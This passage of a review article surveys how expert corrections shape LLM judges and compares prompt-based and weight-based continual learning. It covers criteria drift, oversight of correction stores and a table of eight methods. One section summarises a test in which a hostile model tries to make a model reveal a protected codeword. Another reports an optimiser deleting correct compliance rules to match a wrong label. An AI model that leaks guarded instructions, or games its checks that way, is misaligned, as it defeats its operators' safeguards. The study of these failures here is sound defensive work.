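Another benchmark in the study had three human raters for each answer. On whether the language was acceptable, five judge models agreed with each other as much as people did, with a correlation of 0.36 for both groups. But the correlation between the judges and people was 0.21. On a criterion with a verifiable answer, the judges agreed with people at a rate much closer to that of people with each other. So a team can't use a second judge model to confirm that its corrections worked, at least where the standard is a matter of taste.

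### When the expert's standard changes

Even a judge that learns every correction can end up with contradictory examples, because experts revise their standards as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this shift in standards criteria drift. They watched nine people with experience building language-model applications use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria and grades into automatic checks. Most worked on the provided task, in which a model had to list up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, mentioned in a tweet.

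Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to accept answers that listed mostly proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but must grade outputs to find out what their criteria are.

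One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades. This may be worse for a correction loop than an open contradiction. The stored correction doesn't reflect what the expert believes, but a search for conflicts won't find it because it is consistent with the others.

Contradictory corrections are a particular problem when a tool chooses examples at random. If an expert has changed the standard and half of a large store of corrections still follows the old one, the chance that all five examples in a prompt follow the new standard is about 3%.

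The study was small, and each session allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool. The participants may have changed their criteria because the task was unfamiliar, and an expert who has reviewed contracts for ten years might change theirs less. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would stop the changes, because participants changed their criteria in response to the model's outputs. A new model produces new kinds of output, which could lead to further changes.

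*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs. It raises the question of whether this is real drift or a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. If people are reacting to those outputs, a correction based on one odd batch may not apply well to the next.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how stable expert judgments are over a longer period. They had 63 researchers rate research ideas twice, usually a few weeks apart, and hid one repeated idea among the new ones. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a 0–10 scale, but the increase was not statistically significant. Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would be clear evidence that one person had changed their view. The relative importance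 of criteria such as originality and clarity stayed about the same.

Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues used regression to fit a judge to the first-round ratings, with no corrections in its prompt, and had it choose the ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher. The gain disappeared after they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, but the adjusted estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement of up to 0.45 points. A correction loop carries the same risk, because its judge may match last month's ratings without being any better by today's standard.

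Two contradictory corrections may therefore reflect a new standard or inconsistency by the expert. The team should remove the old correction if the standard has changed, but ask again, or ask several experts, if the expert was inconsistent. Mixing in a few repeated cases, as Zhang and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two.

The judge can change too, for example when a provider updates the model behind it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly having the judge score a fixed set of human-graded outputs. If its scores for them shift, the judge must have changed.

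### Corrections as a means of human oversight

Teams use judges to supervise systems that produce too much for people to read, so experts who correct a judge also control that supervision. The corrections are text, so people can inspect and change them. In LangSmith, a reviewer can open the dataset and edit any example. MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, the documentation for the open-source version of MemAlign, explains how to print the distilled rules. It also describes the "unalign" command, which removes what the judge learned from chosen corrections if an expert was wrong, the requirements have changed, or a customer wants their data removed.

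Deleting a correction doesn't change the grades that the judge has already given, or undo the decisions a team based on them. Rules distilled from corrections can also retain confidential information after the original case is deleted. In Databricks' example, a rule about which tables to combine for a named company could reveal an interest in acquiring it. To delete such a rule on request, a system has to record which corrections it came from. Databricks also argues that teams should be able to trace which memories influenced a given answer.

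People who can read a rule may still be unable to predict its effect. In the notebook test, the distilled rules raised the error on logging from 0.062 to 0.396 when the judge had no stored cases. A reviewer could easily approve such rules and discover the problem only by testing them.

Text can also move to a new model. Databricks calls the model a replaceable part that can read the same store as its predecessor, although its tests adapted each judge separately and did not move a store between models. The agents that Tablan and colleagues studied did benefit from each other's stores. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) instead kept the judge's weights fixed and trained a short series of numbers to place before the prompt. Unlike text, these numbers cannot move to a new model, and no one can read them as a rule.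 The method needed 9,615 human-rated samples and a separate training run for each model and criterion.

A judge that follows corrections faithfully will also follow wrong ones. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that one wrong label in an automated review of business documents led a prompt optimiser to delete correct compliance rules so that the results would match the label. For another judge, which graded code, rewriting the instructions soon stopped improving agreement with the reference scores. This result is weaker evidence about experts, because a model produced the scores for 39 of the 54 code collections.

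Good agreement on corrected cases can also hide errors on other cases. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model wrote programs to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, then revised each program after seeing its errors on 16 labelled passages. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%. On all other passages, agreement with human grades changed by at most 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study revised programs rather than prompts, but a team that looked only at the 16 passages would have thought the revisions had worked.

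As a safeguard, experts can grade a random sample of outputs that never enters the judge's prompt. Corrections can't replace this sample, because experts tend to make them where they already suspect a problem. The sample also has to be fairly large. If a judge agrees with the experts on 80% of 50 outputs, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and reducing it to 4 takes around 400 outputs. Experts need to regrade the sample when their standard changes, or the test will favour a judge that still follows the old one.

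## Direct comparisons with updating the weights

A company that can train its own model has to decide whether to put expert corrections in the prompt or in the weights. Most studies of correction loops don't help much with this decision, because they compare a loop against no learning at all. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, is the broadest direct comparison and tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks. Prompt-based methods adapted fastest and sometimes gained the most, but the best weight-based methods kept more of what they had learned.

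### Eight methods on one small model

Nearly all the experiments used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. In most sequences, each stage supplied about 500 labelled examples, which stand in for an expert's corrections.

| Method | How it learns |
|---|---|
| GEPA | A language model reads failed attempts and rewrites the system prompt, and the best-scoring versions survive |
| ACE | A language model edits a written playbook of lessons after each batch of attempts |
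| SFT | Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers |
| SDFT | Fine-tuning that also pulls the model towards the answers of its own previous version |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely |
| SDPO | Training on pairs of better and worse answers that the model wrote itself |
| Cartridges | The weights stay frozen, and training adjusts a block of numbers placed before the prompt |
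| In-place TTT | Some weights change while the model reads an input, then reset |

Only GEPA and ACE work purely through text. Neither looks up past cases, so both are more like a loop that uses distilled rules than one that retrieves old corrections.

### Moving between domains

The first sequence went from tool use to financial questions to biology. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, repeated the test with most of the same methods and published the exact accuracies:

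| Method | Finance, before training | Finance, just after training on it | Finance, after biology | Average of all three at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 23.2% | 53.2% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| ACE | 22.8% | 44.3% | 34.8% | 42.1% |
| SFT | 24.3% | 29.2% | 10.3% | 34.9% |
| SDFT | 24.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 58.1% |
| SDPO | 23.8% | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 26.2% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 55.6% |

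As in the original test, GEPA lost most of its gain on finance during the biology stage. It had also learned less in the first place, even though a stronger model helped write its prompts.

Updating the weights did not guarantee better retention. SFT ended below its starting level on finance, and its final average was lower than the untrained model's. GRPO kept its financial skill, but its accuracy on tool use fell from 67.7% to 51.2% during the biology stage.

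Some of this forgetting may only be about answer format. Each task required a different format, and a right answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt rewritten for biology could therefore lose points on finance even if the model was still just as good at the arithmetic. A support team would see the same effect if a new rule about tone made the model omit the queue name.

### Changed facts

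The Wikipedia test is closer to the situation of an expert making corrections when a policy changes. In each of three monthly stages, the methods learned from 500 facts that had changed. The test then covered 50 changed facts and 50 stable ones. Scores are the fraction of answers that overlap sufficiently with the right one.

GEPA, which wrote new facts into the prompt, had the highest scores on changed facts, 0.18 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which had done well across domains, fell further on stable facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the weight-based methods. Its average gain on changed facts was 1.6 points, which is less than one of the 50 test facts, and it had no matching loss on stable ones.

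The experiment's design may also explain part of GEPA's lead. GEPA received its reward on a validation set of changed facts. If that set was also the test set, GEPA could have copied the answers into its prompt, while the weight-based methods had to learn from the training facts.

The results changed again after the researchers cleaned the test. They removed the many "changes" that were only reformatted names or reordered lists, and gave partial credit for nearly right answers. The damage to stable facts from SDFT and SDPO then mostly disappeared, but SDFT did not learn the changed facts. Only SDPO and GRPO stood out, each reaching about 0.22 in the final stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model in SDPO's case. The paper names no other exceptions, which suggests that GEPA's lead disappeared after the cleaning, if the rerun included it.

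The evidence that prompts produce large gains on changed facts is therefore weaker than it looks, as is the evidence that self-distillation corrupts old facts. Storing each new fact as a separate entry and retrieving it when needed would avoid rewriting the rest of the prompt, but the study did not test this.

### Weak trends and chained tasks

In another sequence, the task was to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. The methods learned from reports filed in 2015, then 2016, and so on to 2020. Any useful signal in a single report is weak, so a learner has to combine signals from many reports.

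GEPA added general advice about financial analysis to its prompt, and its accuracy on later years dropped. ACE fitted past years better but also failed on later ones. GRPO got worse on both past and later years, probably because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a good judgment. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%.

That last figure is weak evidence. By the end of the sequence only one future year remained, with 50 test reports, and random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time. Shares also rise more often in some years than in others, so a model can beat 50% by always giving the same answer. Cartridges was steadier, at 55% to 58% throughout. The risk for an expert is that a model turns a few noisy corrections into a confident rule, as GEPA did here.

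Prompting did better on the web tasks. An agent had to complete a chain of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular email, with each step depending on the one before. An ACE playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, while fine-tuning raised it from 0% to 40.0%.

These two figures do not show which method is better, because the model that used the playbook had 32 billion weights and the fine-tuned model had 8 billion. The smaller model was also trained on the larger one's successful attempts, which gave it more to learn from than most corrections would. The playbook came from roughly 25 to 30 chains with none held out for testing, so part of its gain may come from being tested on the same chains. Both methods scored close to zero on chains of ten steps.

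### Following instructions under attack

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more lopsided result. The system trains a model while people use it. In the test, Qwen3-8B had to follow several rules in its system prompt, such as never revealing a codeword, while another model played a hostile user. The attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and was told after each one whether it had worked.

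The comparison used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. One version of the model accumulated feedback in its prompt, and three others updated a small set of added weights. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each version followed its rules, averaged over nine runs.

| Method | Groups not yet trained on | Forgetting (points) | All scenarios, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | n/a | n/a | 27.2% |
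| Feedback in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are reinforcement learning methods that train here on whether an attempt passed or failed. In SDPO, a copy of the model answers after seeing feedback on an earlier attempt, and training pushes the model to answer the same way without the feedback. The eight-method comparison uses the name SDPO for a different method.

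The 75.2% includes scenarios the model had trained on, so 61.2% is the better measure of generalisation. It is still more than twice the figure for feedback in the prompt. The forgetting column is less informative because it subtracts the final score from the best score after any earlier stage, and random variation alone makes that difference positive.

Fallah and colleagues argue that text in the prompt helps an attacker more than a defender. The attacker needs only one trick that works, while the defender has to follow every rule at once, and each scenario combines the rules in a new way. Defending is therefore an unusually hard task for a correction loop. Stored corrections did help at the simulated bank, where the same tasks came back with the same right answers.

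### Was the prompt given a fair chance?

The baseline was the simplest kind of loop. It added every piece of feedback to the prompt and dropped the oldest once the total exceeded 20,000 tokens. It did not search for similar cases or distill the feedback into rules. The limit was reasonable, since Qwen3-8B has a window of about 32,800 tokens and the experiment reserved 8,192 for the answer. But 100 scenarios with up to three attacks each can produce 300 entries, and only 50 would fit if each took 400 tokens.

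The content of the entries is a more serious weakness. Each entry recorded the attacker's message, the verdict and a stock sentence of feedback, but not the model's own answer. The prompt therefore never contained an example of a good defence, whereas SDPO's training used the model's successful answers as demonstrations. In StreamBench, past answers helped most when the prompt contained only correct ones, so this baseline left out the most useful content and filled the prompt with hostile messages.

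The published search for good settings lists learning rates and other training choices, but none for the prompt. A larger model might also have used the same feedback better. These factors could account for much of the 51-point gap, though closing it would take a very large improvement.

The researchers also had a stake in the result. Two of the four work at Resolute Labs, and they present the system as a service that developers can connect to an agent with one line of code. Incept Labs, where another author works, paid for the computing. The researchers did not test whether the trained model became worse at ordinary requests, for example by refusing too many of them.

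### Checking old cases before accepting a new rule

GEPA forgets partly because it accepts any new prompt that scores better on the current task, even one that deletes instructions an earlier task needs. Deleting instructions differs from the interference in the theory of in-context learning, where the old examples are still in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues try to prevent this with a collection of prompts, which they call a functional repertoire. It grows as follows.

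1. A language model revises the current prompt using feedback on new examples. The revision must raise the score on those examples and on a separate validation set.
2. The system tests the revision on up to 20 recent examples that the prompt already handles. The revision must keep at least 90% of the old score.
3. If it fails, the system tries to revise each of the other prompts instead, under the same conditions.
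4. If no prompt can take in the change, the system writes a new one, up to a limit of 50.

For each question, a language model reads the available prompts and picks one. The second step is the new safeguard. For a prompt $f$, its revision $f'$ and its stored examples $H$, the rule is

$$R(f'; H) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,R(f; H),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\epsilon$, normally 0.1, is the share of it that the revision may lose.

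On the three-domain sequence, a collection of prompts revised by a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, reached a final average of 63.1%, ahead of every weight-based method. Its accuracy on finance fell by only 1.6 points after the biology stage, compared with 25.1 for GEPA. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own revisions, the final average was 58.75%, almost the same as the 58.74% of SDPO, the best weight-based method.

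The explanation is less convincing than the result. Liu and colleagues also varied parts of the method:

| Version | Gain on finance | Change on earlier tasks during biology |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +30.5 | −11.8 |
| Repertoire, may lose 10% of old score | +44.6 | −0.3 |
| Repertoire, may lose nothing | +31.6 | −3.8 |
| Repertoire, check switched off | +34.1 | −2.6 |
| Repertoire, prompt chosen at random | +37.6 | −1.4 |

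Under the method's rules, the system writes a second prompt only when a revision fails the check, so it never writes one with the check switched off. That version still forgot only 2.6 points, so about four fifths of the improvement over GEPA came from neither the check nor the collection of prompts. Choosing a prompt at random also preserved most of the gains, which would be surprising if each prompt held its own specialised lesson. Some other difference in how the system writes or accepts revisions must matter, but the experiments do not isolate it.

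If an expert changes the standard, the stored examples will still have the old answers, so a correct revision would fail the check. The system might then write a new prompt and keep the old one, and nothing in a new support ticket would show which applies. To avoid this, someone would have to remove the outdated examples first.

Some evidence suggests that the method tolerates change. It had the highest average with both models tested on the tasks from Continual Learning Bench, which include a database whose tables change halfway through. With GPT-5.6-Luna it averaged 36.3, compared with 29.5 for GEPA and 22.2 for keeping past experience in the prompt.

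### Training the prompt and the weights together

A loop can keep some lessons in text only temporarily. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., 2026) alternates between GEPA and reinforcement learning. GEPA first finds several useful prompts for the current model. The model then trains for a few steps with those prompts, and the cycle repeats. GEPA can quickly add details of the task to the prompts, while the weights change more slowly.

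On three tasks (mathematics, predicting the output of code, and checking claims against several documents), the combination needed between a third and about 70% as many training steps to match the best score of reinforcement learning alone. At the same score, it also changed the model's answers up to 70% less, by a standard measure.

This made later learning easier. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model could hardly learn the fact-checking task, and its accuracy dropped to about 0% within 40 steps. After combined training on mathematics, it learned the new task almost as well as an untouched model. In a run that switched tasks every 200 steps, the model with combined training rose from 18.5% to 39.8% on the code task, while the one with reinforcement learning alone peaked at 21.1%.

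What the model learns is divided between the weights and the prompt. On the fact-checking task, accuracy was 21.2% with the trained weights and the learned prompt together, 11.6% with the weights alone and 10.6% with the prompt alone. On mathematics, nearly all of the gain came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues also tried to train the prompt's effect into the weights, but a simple version of this did worse than keeping both. In all of these tasks, large numbers of attempts were scored automatically, and an expert making a dozen corrections a day cannot provide that much feedback.

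### Teaching the model to do without the text

Training a model to behave as if a text were still in its prompt is called context distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the text $d$ and a question $q$. Another, the student, sees only the question. Training changes the student's weights $\hat\theta$ to bring its answers closer to the teacher's:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\; \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta}(y\mid d,q)\,\big\|\,P_{\hat\theta}(y\mid q)\big].$$

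KL measures how much the two sets of answer probabilities differ. In a correction loop, $d$ would be the stored corrections. SDPO in the CLaaS test works on the same principle, so its success depended on how well the model could use feedback in its prompt. In effect, that test compared feedback on the case at hand, which the training then made permanent, with a long list of feedback on other cases.

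Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, adapted the method to ordinary documents. The teacher sees the beginning of a document and the student does not, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions for a later sentence. Nobody has to write questions. One test used 5,000 invented news passages that contradict what the model knew. These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights:

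| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| Fine-tuning, best for new facts | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning, limited forgetting | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% |
| Context distillation, limited forgetting | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% |

The third row differs from the second mainly in how fast the weights changed, so much of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning was avoidable, though avoiding it meant learning fewer new facts. Context distillation learned more with about the same damage. In the other three models, it also had the highest score on new facts among the versions with limited forgetting.

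Even so, the model got fewer than half of the questions right after training on the passages. A company that deleted its corrections after such training would lose many of them. It is safer to keep the text, train on it, and then test which corrections the company can remove from the prompt.

Google's sleep framework makes this transfer a regular part of the model's operation. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares a deployed model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but cannot form lasting new memories. Their model has layers that update at different rates. During a sleep phase, it switches on unused weights in a slower layer and trains them to reproduce what the faster layers have learned. The older weights don't change, which protects earlier knowledge. In a second phase, called dreaming, the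 model writes its own practice material and trains on it with reinforcement learning.

Behrouz and colleagues report that tests on new facts, long texts, learning from few examples and continual learning support using both phases. The design needs a special architecture, so a company can't add it to a model it rents through an API. It also needs spare weights for new lessons, so, much like an external store, it has to either grow or compress what it holds.

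### Editing the weights directly

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, November 2026) describes a method for turning examples into weight changes without any training. A leading model, the editor, received 16 examples of a task and access to the weights of a much smaller model. It had to change those weights so that the small model could do the task with no examples in its prompt. The six tasks included antonyms, capital cities, French translation and simple sums.

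Most often, the editor measured how the examples shifted the small model's internal state and wrote that shift into the weights, usually behind a detector for the format of the question. The results for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights were:

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples, no edit | 0.3% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuning methods, no examples in the prompt | 86.5% to 88.2% |
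| Edits by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% |
| Edits by Claude Opus 5.5, including unfinished runs | 80.5% |

The editors already knew these tasks and often added examples of their own. When GPT-6 Astra had to rely on the 16 examples alone, its average fell to 81.0%. Learning a private company rule would probably resemble this harder condition, since the editor could not fill in missing cases from general knowledge.

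Edits also had side effects. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights noticeably damaged the model's general ability to predict text, but 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did. Some small edits still made the model worse at other tasks.

Changing the question's wording caused the largest drops in accuracy. When the question used a different format, accuracy fell to 13% after weight edits by Claude Fable 5.1 but was still 89% with examples in the prompt. Editors that knew they would be scored on four wordings did well on those four. On five other wordings, their edits scored 20.9%, fine-tuned models scored between 17.1% and 29.8%, and examples in the prompt, rewritten to match each wording, scored 79.9%. In these tests, putting examples in the prompt was much more robust to rewording than changing the weights, although the model was tiny and each method had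 only 16 examples.

### Cost and speed

Liu and colleagues recorded what each method cost over the whole three-domain sequence with Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Repertoire, revisions by Qwen3-8B | $13.60 | 3.9 |
| GEPA | $23.52 | 3.7 |
| SFT | $36.40 | 4.8 |
| ACE | $46.48 | 7.1 |
| SDFT | $81.20 | 10.5 |
| SDPO | $100.80 | 13.0 |
| GRPO | $151.20 | 19.5 |

Prompts were mostly cheaper, but the table leaves out the charge for text sent to a hosted model, so it understates the cost of GEPA and ACE. It also leaves out the cost of using the result. If a learned prompt adds 2,000 tokens to every call, at a dollar per million tokens, the added cost cancels the $87 saved by choosing the repertoire over SDPO after about 44,000 calls. A busy support desk could make that many calls in weeks, while a specialist who asks 20 questions a day would take about six years.

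Adding one correction to a prompt is the fastest update because it can affect the next answer, but weight updates are not always slow. In the CLaaS test, a training step took 5 to 10 seconds on one processor while the model kept answering on another. Editing weights cost about $1 per run with GPT-6 Astra and $4 to $7 with the other editors.

### Undoing a lesson, and losing one

A single correction is easy to delete from text but hard to remove from the weights. CLaaS keeps its changes in a separate set of weights and saves them after each group of scenarios, so an operator could go back to an earlier version but would lose every good lesson learned since. A small direct edit might be easier to reverse because it can consist of a few identifiable units, but Skianis and Likas did not test removal.

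Like the stores in the banking trial, learned prompts can move between models. Qwen3-8B reached a final average of 65.0% with prompts that Liu and colleagues developed using GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 63.1% with prompts developed on Qwen3-8B itself. Updated weights normally work only in the model they were trained from, so a company that replaces its model needs the old corrections to train the new one.

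A lesson in the prompt is easy to delete, but it works only while it is there. Without the 16 examples, the small Qwen model's accuracy drops from 89.3% to 0.3%. The fact-checking model, whose prompt and weights were trained together, loses nearly half of its accuracy without its prompt. Lessons can also be left out by accident. A second team might connect to the same model without connecting to the store, and would then get the original mistakes back, however many times the first team's expert had corrected them.
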